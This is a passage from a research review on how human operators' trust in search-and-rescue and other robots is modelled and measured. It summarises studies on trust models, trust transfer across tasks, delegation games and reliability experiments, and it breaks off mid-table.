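OPTIMo's weak point is that it will tend to infer trust when the operator doesn't take over, even if the operator is busy with the ground robot. It can represent some ambiguity of this kind. Xu describes a supervisor who inattentively keeps pressing a "trust gained" button while the robot fails, which leads the model to assign more probability to high and low trust than to the levels between them.

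Xu gathered data from 21 robotics researchers at a Canadian field trial in 2014. They supervised a simulated drone as it followed the edges of roads, forest paths and coastlines. They could steer it with a gamepad, and they rated their trust after each session of about a minute. They were told to set aside any doubts about the robot's intentions, so the ratings mainly concern competence.

Participants' trust ratings were strongly related to how often they took over from the drone, and only weakly related to how often its software lost the edge. This supports using takeovers as evidence of trust. But when participants saw the same scenes a second time, they took over about as often as before even though their trust ratings had changed, so takeovers don't reflect all the changes in trust that people report.

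Xu fits a separate version of OPTIMo to each person, using the first five sessions to predict the last five. For one participant whose results Xu reports in detail, predicted trust differed from the ratings by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 72 per cent of windows, the model correctly predicted whether this person would take over. That is a modest result, because always guessing the more common answer would be right at least half the time. Each good window raised this person's trust by 0.0064. The first bad window lowered it by 0.0118, and each further one lowered it by 0.0089, about 1.4 times the gain from a good window.

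A robot that can estimate its operator's trust can also try to change it. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a table-clearing robot that planned its actions using a model that treated trust as a hidden variable. The study tested this approach with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot. The robot moved low-risk objects first to build trust and sometimes failed on purpose to lower it, because the team did not perform best when trust was at its highest. Deliberate failure would be hard to justify in a collapsed building, but the result supports calibrating trust rather than maximizing it.

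### Carrying a belief from one task to another

OPTIMo and the Beta model each produce a single trust value for a robot doing one kind of work, but the operator at the apartment block has to judge the robot's skill at several kinds, including some it has not yet tried. Soh, Xie and colleagues studied how trust in a robot carries over from a task people have watched to one they haven't in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018).

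In one study, 32 participants watched a real robot with an arm do household tasks, which involved picking things up and moving around a room. Separately, they rode in a virtual-reality self-driving car as it parked and handled junctions. Each participant first sorted the tasks into easy and difficult ones, then saw the robot either succeed at two similar tasks or fail at both. They rated how much they trusted it to do three other tasks before and after seeing this.

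People's trust in the household robot differed by an average of 0.28 points on a seven-point scale between a task they had watched and another in the same category, and by 1.78 points when the second task was in the other category. Some trust still spread between categories. Trust gained from a success also transferred more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving experiment, people who had seen the car succeed at a difficult task gave easier tasks ratings within about 1.25 points of that task's rating. The difference was 2.43 points for people who had seen it succeed at an easy task and then rated difficult ones. Loss of trust after a failure seemed to spread from easy tasks to hard ones, but this result was not statistically significant.

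These findings help reconcile the plant studies with the robot-dog experiment, which conflict over whether trust spreads from one task to another. How much trust transfers depends on how similar the tasks seem to the person judging. An overall trust score doesn't show this variation. In Soh and colleagues' study, scores on a general trust questionnaire correlated at 0.93 or more with trust in tasks of the same category and difficulty as those people had watched, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks from another category.

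Their main model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating a whole curve or surface from a few points. It places tasks on a kind of map and gives each one a hidden score. The similarity between two tasks shrinks with the distance between them:

similarity = e^(−distance²)

After the first result, the score of every other task changes in proportion to its similarity to the observed task. If searching a flat has a similarity of 0.8 to searching a stairwell and 0.1 to clearing rubble, a success that raises the flat score by 1 raises the stairwell score by 0.8 and the rubble score by 0.1. The model then converts each score into a trust value between 0 and 1, allowing for the score's uncertainty.

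Similarity alone cannot explain why a robot's success at one task raises trust more for easier tasks than for harder ones, since the similarity between a flat and a stairwell is the same in both directions. Soh and colleagues therefore gave the model imaginary earlier successes and failures to represent what people expect of robots before they see one work. A hybrid version added a neural network to correct the Bayesian updates. The corrections were often large, which suggests that people don't revise their trust purely by Bayes' rule.

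The map comes from the words in each task's description, which is convenient but crude. After one set of observations, the model assigned a trust of 0.83 to the robot's ability to "Navigate to the moon" because the phrase resembles other navigation tasks. A rescue version could make a similar but subtler mistake with "search a warm room" and "search a burning room", which have similar wording even though a thermal camera may work in only one of them.

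### Comparing a robot's capabilities with a task's requirements

Another approach asks what each task demands. Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, give a robot a level from 0 to 1 on each of several capabilities, and give each task a minimum level on the same capabilities. For one capability, the chance of success is:

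[1 ÷ (1 + e^(*k* × (required level − robot's level)))]^*z*

The chance of success is high when the robot's capability exceeds the task's requirement and low when it falls short. The constant *k* sets how sharply the chance changes, and *z* adjusts the shape of the curve. If a task needs several capabilities, its chance of success is the product of the chances for each one, so a single serious weakness is enough to make trust low.

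The person judging doesn't know the robot's true capability levels, so the model represents their belief about each capability as a range, initially 0 to 1, in which every value is equally likely. When a task requires a level within the range, success raises the lower limit to that level and failure reduces the upper limit to it. A surprising result on a task outside the range widens the range again.

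Suppose a drone finds a dummy in a clear room that needs a sensing level of 0.4, then fails in a smoky one that needs 0.8. The operator now believes the drone's sensing level is between 0.4 and 0.8. If *k* is very large, as in the version Azevedo-Sa and colleagues propose for robots that judge people, the operator fully trusts the drone in any room that needs 0.4 or less. Trust then falls linearly between 0.4 and 0.8, so it is 0.75 for a room that needs 0.5 and 0.25 for one that needs 0.7. Unlike a similarity score, this rule needs no imaginary observations to extend success to easier tasks and failure to harder ones.

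The updating rule gives odd results in two cases for a robot like the one on the stairwell. When a task needs both vision and grip, a failure can lower the upper limit on both, even if the operator saw the gripper slip. A failure also sets the same upper limit whether the robot has succeeded at that level once or fifty times. The Beta model handles the second case better because it counts results. For robots that have long records of a person's work, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues suggest fitting the ranges to success rates instead.

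In an online test of the model, 284 people in the United States rated how much sensing and computer processing a self-driving car would need for each of four driving tasks. They then watched short videos of a simulated car succeeding or failing at three of the tasks, and after each video rated their trust in its ability to do the fourth.

*Using Trust for Heterogeneous Human-Robot Team Task Allocation* (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2021) discusses using the model to divide tasks between a person and a robot, which is possible because the model can also represent the robot's estimate of the person. At the apartment block, this might mean giving the drone a room that needs good sensing and the operator a room that needs judgement. Task demands seem worth including, since *When To Seek Help* (2024), which concerns robots that ask a supervisor for assistance, cites earlier work ranking the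 task and surroundings second only to the robot itself in their influence on trust.

### How closely the models match people's ratings

All the errors below are on a scale from 0 to 1. Guo and Yang report a root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, while the others report the average size of the error.

| Model | Ratings it predicted | Error | Other models on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
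| Beta model (Guo and Yang) | Trust in simulated drones, trial by trial | 0.072 | Older time-series model 0.101; simplified OPTIMo 0.139 |
| Hybrid transfer model (Soh and colleagues) | Household tasks, people new to the model | 0.158 | OPTIMo-like model 0.182; constant trust 0.249 |
| Hybrid transfer model (Soh and colleagues) | Driving tasks, people new to the model | 0.172 | OPTIMo-like model 0.208; constant trust 0.266 |
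| Requirements model (Azevedo-Sa and colleagues) | A driving task that people had not watched | 0.196 | Gaussian process 0.220; OPTIMo-like model 0.280 |

The Beta model's error was low partly because frequent ratings made prediction easier. Each new person gave ten ratings in training and another after every tenth trial. When the ratings came only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085. Guo and Yang compared their model with two others, but not with the simplest prediction, that a person's trust stays at their last rating. Since most people's ratings settled after the early trials, that prediction might have done well.

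The transfer models predicted ratings from people who were not in their training data. Their predictions were typically off by about one step on a seven-point scale, or about 0.17 if the scale runs from 0 to 1. This error was roughly a third lower than the error from assuming constant trust. The hybrid model did about as well on tasks left out of its training, with errors of 0.156 for household jobs and 0.163 for driving.

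OPTIMo performs worst among the trust models in these comparisons, but none of the comparisons tested it on its main purpose. The researchers used versions without takeovers, either because their data contained none or because they wanted every model to use the same information. The requirements model had an advantage because it used each participant's own ratings of how demanding the tasks were, while the Gaussian process had only the wording of the tasks. Its lead may therefore come as much from those ratings as from its equations. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues acknowledge that needing the extra ratings is a drawback in practice.

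An average error of 0.16 to 0.20 is also large compared with the differences that decide whether an operator takes over. In the worked example, the operator who kept delegating and the one who took over differed by only 0.11. Even a model that predicts ratings as well as the best of these transfer models could often be wrong about which operator will take back control.

### A simulation of whole teams

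Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulates teams of two to ten people and robots, whereas the models above describe one person at a time. In an agent-based simulation, each simulated individual follows a few rules, and the researcher observes how the group behaves. The simulated people gain or lose trust as nearby robots complete or fail tasks, and they also respond to how openly and how often the robots communicate. The study collected no new data from people.

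Kalluri tuned the rates at which trust rises and falls to match a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and others, which statistically summarized earlier experiments. The meta-analysis was also the source for weighting failures 1.5 times as heavily as successes, and stress levels came from physiological studies. Kalluri assumed other settings, including the distance at which people notice a result, each scenario's starting level of trust and the rule that robots never improve.

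The simulation reproduced the meta-analysis's main finding, a correlation of about 0.6 between a robot's reliability and trust in it. Four of eight such correlations fell within the meta-analysis's ranges, and the simulation ranked the factors in roughly the right order of importance (rank correlation 0.833, where 1 is perfect). Kalluri tuned parts of the simulation to the same meta-analysis, so these matches are weaker support than a correct prediction of new data would be. The paper also gives two different figures, 69 and 142, for the number of studies in the meta-analysis.

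The simulation did not reproduce the greater effect of failures on trust. Kalluri expected total losses of trust to be about 1.5 times total gains, but they averaged only 0.31 times the gains. Kalluri argues that even if each failure lowers trust more than each success raises it, total losses can be smaller than total gains if failures are rare or robots can repair the damage. That is mathematically correct, but the gap could equally arise because the simulated people forgive failures too easily.

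Trust ended highest, at 73 out of 100, in the team whose robots were only 40 per cent reliable, and lowest, at 38, in a team whose robots were 90 per cent reliable. Kalluri presents the first case as dangerous overtrust, but that team began at 70 and the other at 20, so most of the difference was there from the start. Trust rose by about 18 points with the reliable robots and only 3 with the unreliable ones.

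It is still odd that trust rose at all in robots that fail more often than they succeed. Under the Beta model with equal weights, a person's trust would drift down from 0.7 towards 0.4. An experiment with such an unreliable robot could show which of the two predictions is right, but the least reliable drones in Guo and Yang's data were right 70 per cent of the time.

### Outcomes nobody sees

Guo and Yang assume that a person learns immediately whether the robot succeeded. In Kalluri's simulation, people learn from results they are close enough to notice. Neither assumption suits a drone that reports that a room is empty, because the operator can't tell whether the report is correct or the drone missed someone.

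People's beliefs about a robot's skill depend on more than the outcomes they see. Soh and colleagues' participants rated the robots before watching them do anything, and those with more experience of robots started with more trust. Participants also changed their ratings for tasks they never watched. Several of Xu's participants said their trust changed when the drone did something unpredictable. In Xie and colleagues' game, people kept judging a drone during two further tasks without seeing the results. People can also learn from their teammates' experience, and Kalluri describes a 2024 model that includes this.

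In most of these cases, though, people had seen the robot succeed or fail at something. The experiments provide much less evidence about how people's beliefs about a robot's skill change when they keep using it without ever learning the results. Soh and colleagues call this an open question.

Suppose an operator's trust in a drone starts at 0.50, with α = 2 and β = 2. The drone then reports ten rooms in a row as empty, and nobody checks. The operator's trust would rise to 0.86 if they counted every report as a success, but stay at 0.50 if they learned only from confirmed results.

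A third operator might reason more carefully, knowing that about one room in ten is occupied and that the drone never raises a false alarm. The drone is equally likely to be good, detecting nine people in ten, or weak, detecting six in ten. A good drone would report 91 per cent of rooms as empty and a weak one 94 per cent, so ten reports of empty rooms raise the probability that the drone is weak from 50 to 58 per cent and lower the operator's estimate of its detection rate from 0.75 to 0.73.

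The same ten reports therefore raise one operator's trust sharply, leave another's unchanged and slightly lower a third's. Researchers could find out which response is most common by hiding a known number of dummies in a building, keeping the misses secret, and asking operators after each floor what share of the dummies they think the drone is finding.

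## Online games in which people choose whether to delegate

Researchers can set a simulated robot's competence and then check whether people judge it correctly. Online games with such robots give hundreds of people the same choice between leaving a task to the robot and paying to take it over. Researchers make up the success rates in these games, so the rates don't show what real drones can do.

### One drone in four versions

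Xie and colleagues recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each earned $3 for half an hour, and high scorers could earn another $10. The researchers told half the participants that a drone chose its own destinations and the other half that another player chose them, but the same software made the choices for both groups.

In each round of searching, participants saw two locations with different weather and different numbers of targets. They said which one they would choose, and predicted where the drone would go and whether it would succeed. Then they either left the choice to the drone or gave up 3 points to choose its location themselves. After seeing the result, they rated the drone's skill, its willingness to take risks and their overall trust in it. After five rounds of searching, participants made similar choices in three rounds of mapping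 and three of firefighting, but without learning the results.

Each participant met one of four drones, which was either competent or weak and either bold or cautious. Competence determined how often the drone succeeded at searching:

| Weather | Competent drone | Weak drone |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 66% |
| Rain | 83% | 0% |
| Thunderstorm | 66% | 0% |

Boldness determined where the drone went. The software converted the points on offer into a utility and chose the location with the higher average utility:

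utility = (1 − e^(−*a* × points)) ÷ *a*

The constant *a* was −0.2 for the bold drone and 0.8 for the cautious one. In an invented example, a competent drone can earn 2 points by searching in clear weather or 6 by searching in a thunderstorm. The bold version calculates values of about 2.5 and 7.7 for these options, so it flies into the storm. The cautious version calculates 1.0 and 0.8, so it stays in the clear, although the storm offers more points on average.

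Weak drones always failed in rain, so software that used their true success rates would never choose rain over clear weather. The weak, bold drone evidently took risks, so its software probably used other rates. Its failures therefore came from poor choices as well as poor skill.

People noticed both differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the competent drones' skill at 0.52 on average and the weak ones' at 0.29. They rated the bold drones at 0.66 for risk-taking and the cautious ones at 0.42. The skill score measures agreement that the drone was "excellent at finding the targets in all weather conditions", not an estimated success rate, so it can't show whether people overtrusted or undertrusted the drone.

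### Caution mistaken for competence

At the end of the game, participants chose which of four descriptions fitted their drone. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage among people who thought they were working with a robot, and the second is for those who thought they were working with a person.

| Actual drone | Judged competent, bold | Judged competent, cautious | Judged weak, bold | Judged weak, cautious |
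|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, bold | 65 / 75 | 20 / 15 | 15 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Competent, cautious | 25 / 17.5 | 57.5 / 72.5 | 7.5 / 5 | 10 / 5 |
| Weak, bold | 12.5 / 27.5 | 7.5 / 2.5 | 70 / 65 | 10 / 5 |
| Weak, cautious | 10 / 10 | 22.5 / 52.5 | 15 / 12.5 | 52.5 / 25 |

People misjudged the weak, cautious drone most often, with 32.5 per cent of the robot group and 62.5 per cent of the human group calling it competent. The drone kept to clear weather, where it succeeded 66 per cent of the time. A competent drone that flew only into thunderstorms would have had the same record. A model that only counts successes and failures, like Guo and Yang's, can't be used to distinguish the two drones, and a person can distinguish them only by taking the weather into account.

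The weak, cautious drone is even harder to distinguish from the competent, cautious one, because both choose easy targets. Anyone who knew the true success rates could identify the weak drone the first time it failed in clear weather. But that drone had about a one in eight chance of completing five clear-weather searches in a row, and participants probably didn't know the true rates. The paper's example screen shows success rates of 50, 30 and 10 per cent, which match neither drone. Xie and colleagues suggest that participants also lacked a basis for comparison, because each saw only one drone.

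The percentages appear to come from about 40 people per row, so each could be off by as much as 15 points. The 30-point gap between the two groups is still larger than chance would usually produce. Its cause is unclear, but people may see caution in another person as good judgement, and therefore as a sign of skill.

At the apartment block, a drone might refuse smoky rooms and build an excellent record in clear ones. This does no harm while the software chooses the rooms, and a weak drone that avoids hard jobs is safer than one that attempts them. It becomes dangerous if an operator takes the record as proof of general skill and orders the drone into smoke. A log that listed results for clear and smoky rooms separately would show that the record doesn't cover smoke.

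### Why people took over

Inferred competence had more influence than inferred intention on how much people said they trusted the drone. For the 200 people in the robot group, Xie and colleagues fitted this equation, with every score on a scale from 0 to 1:

trust = 0.21 + 0.42 × inferred competence + 0.18 × inferred risk-taking

The competent and weak drones differed by 0.23 in inferred competence, which corresponds to a difference in trust of about 0.10. The bold and cautious drones differed by 0.24 in inferred risk-taking, which corresponds to a difference in trust of about 0.04. People trusted a drone slightly more if they thought it took risks. This may be because the statement they rated described a drone that "attempts to find a higher number of targets", which sounds like effort as well as risk.

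Decisions to delegate, by contrast, depended most on whether the drone's attitude to risk seemed to match the participant's own. In the fitted model, a typical person who rates the drone's competence at 0.5 and prefers the safer location delegates about 75 per cent of the time to a drone that seems cautious and 66 per cent to one that seems bold. If the same person prefers the riskier location, the figures are 60 per cent for the cautious-seeming drone and 72 per cent for the bold-seeming one. Raising inferred competence from 0.29 to 0.52 adds only four or five percentage points to the probability of delegating.

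This is partly a result of the rules. A participant who took over could change the destination but was still using the same drone. Taking over could therefore correct a drone that was heading to the wrong place, but it did little to help with one that was bad at searching. An operator who steers a ground robot by hand also replaces some of the robot's skill with their own, so judgments of a robot's competence may matter more to takeovers in real work.

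The researchers also compared models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores models on how well they fit the data, with a penalty for extra terms. Lower scores are better, and analysts usually treat a gap of more than 10 as strong evidence for the lower-scoring model. Compared with the full model, the score was 39 points worse without inferred competence, 84 points worse without inferred intention, and 82 points worse with only a single trust score. The trust-only model also lacked the participant's own preference between the two options, which put it at a disadvantage. AIC doesn't measure how often a model predicts a choice correctly. Still, knowing only how much someone trusted the drone would leave out information about when that person would take over.

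People who thought they had a human partner reported more trust than the robot group did, and said their partner's decisions were more like their own. However, they did not delegate significantly more often.

### Beliefs carried to another task

The mapping and firefighting tasks showed what people assumed about a drone in work they had not seen it do. Mapping needed the same skill as searching, taking photographs in bad weather, but both mapping locations had the same weather, so the choice was between a wide, rough map and a narrow, accurate one. Firefighting needed a different skill but again involved a choice between safer and riskier locations. If people kept their beliefs about the drone's skill and intentions separate, the competence they inferred should have carried over better to mapping, and the risk-taking they inferred should have carried over better to firefighting.

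Xie and colleagues measured how far each score moved from its level in the searching task, so a smaller difference means more transfer. Inferred competence moved by 0.14 for mapping and 0.17 for firefighting, while inferred risk-taking moved by 0.22 for mapping and 0.16 for firefighting. As predicted, competence transferred more to mapping and risk-taking more to firefighting. Both results were statistically significant, although one sentence in the paper reverses the risk-taking result. Overall trust transferred about equally to both tasks.

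These gaps are only three and six points on a 100-point scale. People who had watched the drone take photographs applied their opinion of its skill to firefighting almost as much as to more photography. Some of the change in ratings may be noise, because people rarely give the same rating twice.

Soh and colleagues' laboratory experiments found a much sharper boundary between kinds of task. The gap between similar and dissimilar household tasks was a quarter of the rating scale. The study's design may have widened this gap. Sorting the tasks beforehand drew participants' attention to the differences, and they watched the household robot work live in a room like a studio flat. Picking up a cup and crossing a room also look less alike than two jobs for the same drone.

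Some participants compared the tasks closely when giving their reasons. One trusted the robot with a can of chips because the can was shaped like a soda bottle the robot had already handled. Another thought that a robot unable to get round a stationary object could not follow a moving one.

Soh and colleagues kept the failures mild so that people would not lose all trust in the robots. The robot missed its grip or went to the wrong place, and the simulated car stopped short of a parking space or drove off the road and halted. The experiments therefore can't show whether distrust would stay within one kind of task after a serious failure, such as a robot arm bringing down part of a stairwell.

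### Judging a search by its pattern

People can also judge a robot's skill by the way it moves. In *Human Trust of Autonomous Agent Varies With Strategy and Capability*, Dekarske and Joshi (2021) asked 14 people to search an on-screen grid alongside a series of software partners. Trust rose with the partner's competence, and the partner's search strategy also had a statistically significant effect.

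In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) repeated the game with 80 people, whose average age was 20. Each person moved a small spotlight over a hidden grid of 49 circles, looking for between 5 and 15 with odd-coloured centres. They had 20 seconds, too little time to check every circle alone. The partner searched at the same time and then reported 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the odd circles it had passed over. It moved row by row, wandered at random, or went straight from one odd circle to the next.

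After each of the 63 rounds, the game showed how many odd circles there had been, so people could notice the partner's misses. The researchers rescaled the trust ratings so that each person's lowest was 0 and highest was 1. Average trust at the three levels of competence was 0.18, 0.37 and 0.53 among people whose partner's competence changed from round to round, and 0.22, 0.37 and 0.57 among people whose partner stayed at the same level for 21 rounds at a time.

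On average, people ranked the partners correctly when they had feedback, but competence explained only about a fifth of the variation in individual ratings. Adding earlier rounds to the competence model reduced its typical prediction error from 0.097 to 0.067 for the group whose partners kept changing. A model fitted to the other group had an error of 0.094 when applied to this group, little better than competence alone. The order of good and bad results seems to matter, but this experiment did not produce a rule that works for any order.

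People's paths also showed some reliance on their partners. With the lawnmower partner, they tended to search outside its area, which makes sense only if they were prepared to use its report. With the other two partners, which were more often near the middle, they spent more time at the edges. Some went back over ground the partner had covered, perhaps to check it.

An earlier analysis by Dekarske and colleagues found that people gave higher trust ratings to partners whose strategy was easier to follow. Predictable movement helps two searchers divide the ground. But the lawnmower partner followed the same rows whether it reported every odd circle or only one in five. Likewise, a drone's track on a map shows which rooms it has visited but not whether it would have noticed someone lying in them.

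### Failures of skill and failures of good faith

Khavas, Robinette and colleagues designed search games to compare a robot that is unable to help its team with one that chooses not to, an idea they set out in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021). In the three-dimensional version, described in *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022), an unskilled robot and a selfish robot both collect targets that cost the team 100 points, but the selfish robot's targets also add 100 points to its own score. Because the team's loss is the same, any difference in trust should come from how people explain the loss.

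*Trust in human-robot collaboration* (Nagy, 2023), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, used a later version of the game by Robinette and colleagues. Each participant searched a maze for gold coins for 30 seconds while a robot called Pepper searched another area out of sight. The participant and Pepper then each decided, without knowing the other's choice, whether to add their coins to a team score or keep them. If both contributed, the game multiplied their coins together, so they could earn far more together than separately. If only one contributed, that player's coins earned nothing.

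Pepper behaved well for three rounds. In the last four rounds, the unskilled version found no coins but contributed as promised, and multiplying by zero left the team with nothing. The selfish version found three to five coins a round and kept them, so the team again got nothing.

The thesis included a replication with 51 people, in which Pepper offered no apology or excuse. Overall trust was almost the same after both kinds of failure, at 3.81 out of 7 for the unskilled robot and 3.62 for the selfish one, whereas Robinette and colleagues had found that selfishness damaged overall trust more. However, people in the replication rated the unskilled robot lower for competence (3.90 against 5.05), and by the last round they rated the selfish one far lower for honesty (2.54 against 5.14).

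Participants also rated Pepper's "performance" in a separate question. By the last round, the robot that found nothing scored 3.91 and the one that found a lot scored 3.88, so a researcher who relied on this question alone would have wrongly concluded that people saw both robots as equally unskilled. People probably thought the question was about what Pepper had done for the team.

In the last round, 22 per cent of people with the unskilled robot kept their coins, compared with 61 per cent of those with the selfish one. Nagy reports that the difference in choices was not significant, but the test was weak because it compared only seven percentages from each condition, four of them from before the failures could have had any effect. When the people in the last round are compared directly, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a hundred times. That figure overstates the evidence,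 because the last round had the widest gap.

If the pattern is real, the points don't explain it. Contributing earned nothing with either robot, yet most people kept contributing to the one that tried and failed. They may have expected its luck to change. They may also have wanted to reward it for keeping its word, much as the students in Manor and colleagues' study kept following an attentive but incompetent robot dog. A search team could similarly keep using a drone that reports reliably every hour but has a faulty camera.

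The full experiment also tested messages that Pepper sent after each failure. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), the journal version, reports that selfish failures did more harm to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again. Offers of compensation were the most effective response. In one offer, Pepper promised to find extra coins in the next round, but the unskilled version still found none. Such promises therefore raised people's trust in a robot that was not improving, which made their trust a less accurate reflection of its skill.

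### Small payments, online volunteers and scripted robots

A game with a few dollars at stake cannot predict how often operators will delegate in an emergency, because the threshold for delegating rises with the harm that failure would cause. Mistaking caution for competence is an error of reasoning that higher stakes would not necessarily prevent, though people with more to lose might pay closer attention to the weather.

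Professional knowledge could make a larger difference, but these games recruited online workers and young adults, not emergency workers. An experienced drone pilot knows that flying in clear weather is easy and may give a drone little credit for succeeding in it. Repeating the game with pilots would be an inexpensive way to test this.

Researchers also tend to remove inattentive participants. Nagy excluded 34 of the 268 people in the full experiment because they could not correctly report what Pepper had done with its coins in the last two rounds. This is reasonable when the aim is to compare reactions to two kinds of failure. But operators watching several screens may also miss what a robot did, and they still have to decide whether to use it.

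Scripts let researchers give two failures exactly the same consequences, which rarely happens with real robots. They also simplify the operator's problem. In the searching rounds of the drone game, the screen showed the weather and the result appeared at once, so participants could separate skill from choice of task. Some newer simulations make this harder. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) simulates a group of robots that fly in a ring and look for 30 survivors in an area 50 kilometres square. A tighter ring detects survivors more reliably, but the robots must trade speed against confirmed detections before their fuel runs out. If they find few survivors, the count alone does not show whether the cause was poor sensors, a ring that was too wide or a lack of fuel.

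## Laboratory missions in which the robot makes mistakes

Researchers can also put a person in charge of a real or simulated robot, give them other work to do at the same time, and make the robot fail at planned moments. These laboratory missions resemble the apartment block more than online games do, because a busy operator may not notice a failure. Many of the experiments are more than ten years old.

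### How strongly performance affects trust

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) pooled earlier research in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. Of the 29 studies they found from 1996 to 2010, 10 reported usable correlations and 11 reported usable experiments. A correlation shows how closely trust rises and falls with something else, on a scale from −1 to 1. For experiments, they used Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average trust measured in standard deviations.

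| Influence on trust | Correlation (number of studies) | Experimental effect, *d* (number of studies) |
|---|---|---|
| The robot, overall | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| The robot's performance, such as its failure rate | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| The robot's attributes, such as its personality | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| The environment, such as the team and the task | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |
| The person | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |

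Performance had the largest effect on both measures. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.71 means the average person with the better robot trusted it more than about 76 per cent of people with the worse robot did theirs. A correlation of 0.34 is more modest, accounting for about 12 per cent of the variation in trust.

The experimental figure for performance comes from two studies with 554 participants in all. Their results were close, at 0.71 and 0.74, but Hancock and colleagues warn that so few studies may not give a stable estimate. Results from the five correlational studies varied widely. Sampling error explains only about 3 per cent of that variation, so performance probably mattered far more in some settings than in others. There were also too few studies to show that the operator's experience or personality is unimportant. Nearly all the studies measured self-reported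 trust once, after people had finished with the robot, so they don't show how trust changed during the work or when people took over.

*Evolving Trust in Robots*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and others, expanded the 2011 analysis. It kept the same three categories and found significant influences in each, including the person. Kalluri used it to tune a simulation of robot teams, with a target correlation of about 0.6 between reliability and trust, well above the 2011 figure of 0.34 for performance.

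Another review, *A meta analysis of vulnerability and trust in human robot interaction*, recommends improving robots' performance where users are unsure how reliable a robot will be, as they are in most rescue work. But the review found no significant difference between kinds of vulnerability, so it doesn't show that performance matters more in these situations than in others.

### Errors early, midway and late in a run

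Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, studied what happens when a robot becomes less reliable partway through a job. Participants took a real robot through a slalom course and could let it drive itself or share the driving. Their pay depended on how well they followed the correct path, avoided collisions, finished quickly and did a secondary task. In some runs, the robot's self-driving became less reliable early, midway or late, at places the researchers had chosen. After each wrong turn, a recorded voice announced how many there had been and what they had cost.

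The drops in reliability affected participants' trust, how often and when they changed control mode, and how well they thought they had done themselves. Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, reanalysed the data in 2012 and counted the changes of mode in either direction:

| When reliability dropped | Changes of mode | Changes prompted by a warning |
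|---|---|---|
| Early | 125 | 11 |
| Midway | 181 | 17 |
| Late | 94 | 11 |

People changed mode most often when the drop came midway, but only 39 of the 400 changes followed a warning about a wrong turn. Participants may have noticed some errors before the voice announced them, or changed mode because a stretch of the course looked difficult. A model like Xu's OPTIMo, which estimates trust partly from takeovers, would therefore need to account for many takeovers that were not responses to an announced error.

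It is less clear when people reacted fastest. Kaniarasu and colleagues report that, in the original analysis, people took twice as long to leave autonomous mode after a midway drop as after an early one. In their own analysis of changes that followed a warning, the delay was longest for early drops. The two analyses cover different sets of changes, and the second includes only 39, so neither is a dependable guide to how quickly an operator will step in.

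Questionnaires at the end of a run can also hide the effect of timing, because people tend to remember the beginning and the end best. The team therefore ran a follow-up with 12 participants that measured trust during the run as well. Yanco reports in *Designing Robots for Humans* that early drops in reliability damaged trust more than drops midway or late in the run.

This may partly result from how the researchers summarised each run. They used the area under the trust curve, which adds up trust over the whole run. Suppose trust falls by 40 points out of 100 after an error and never recovers. If the error comes a quarter of the way through, average trust for the run is 30 points lower. If it comes three-quarters of the way through, the average is only 10 points lower, even though trust fell by the same amount.

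*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) reports that people in the 2012 experiment were also slower to return to autonomous mode after the robot improved than they had been to leave it. An operator who takes over in a smoky corridor may keep steering by hand in clear air, where the robot would do well.

In another version of the follow-up experiment, 16 people saw an indicator of how well the robot was working. They chose the better control mode more often than people without the indicator, but they also changed mode more often and had a higher workload. Yanco reports no difference in trust, while a project summary on the grants database Grantome says such feedback can improve it. The comparison is uncertain because the average age was 22 for people with the indicator and 37 for those without it. Yanco recommends showing feedback only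 when the robot is failing.

### Errors that operators do not notice

An error can lower an operator's trust only if the operator knows about it. *Human factors of semi-autonomous robots for urban search and rescue* (Gabrecht, 2016), a thesis on simulated urban search, separated a robot's programmed reliability from its observed performance, meaning the successes and failures that each participant saw. Some participants couldn't tell reliable robots from less reliable ones, possibly because they missed some of the mistakes.

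When the search was more complex, people let the robot find more of the targets and also overlooked more of its errors. Similarly, according to the Grantome summary of the project behind the slalom experiments, reducing operators' awareness of the situation increased their trust. At the apartment block, an operator's trust in the drone could therefore rise during the busiest hour just because the operator has stopped noticing its mistakes.

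Gabrecht found that reliability was still the main influence on trust, workload and team performance. People who received fuller explanations from the robot judged it more competent and less prone to malfunction. The robot also appeared more trustworthy when its workings were more visible, but neither change improved the team's results. Gabrecht treats the apparent gain in trustworthiness with caution because the experiment directly manipulated some of the qualities that the trust questionnaire measured.

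Only a robot with an average reliability of 97 per cent significantly improved the team's performance and shortened the mission compared with steering by hand. Gabrecht wrote in 2016 that no real robot was that reliable. The finding is still a useful warning that a robot can be right most of the time without helping, because the operator has to supervise it and correct its errors.

Some errors look like competent work even to a person who is watching. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 either on the robot or on the toss of a coin, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers gave the confidence rating a plus sign for a bet on the robot and a minus sign for a bet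 on the coin. The scores therefore ran from −5 to 5, and they changed as follows after people saw a single failure:

| What the robot did | Average change in score |
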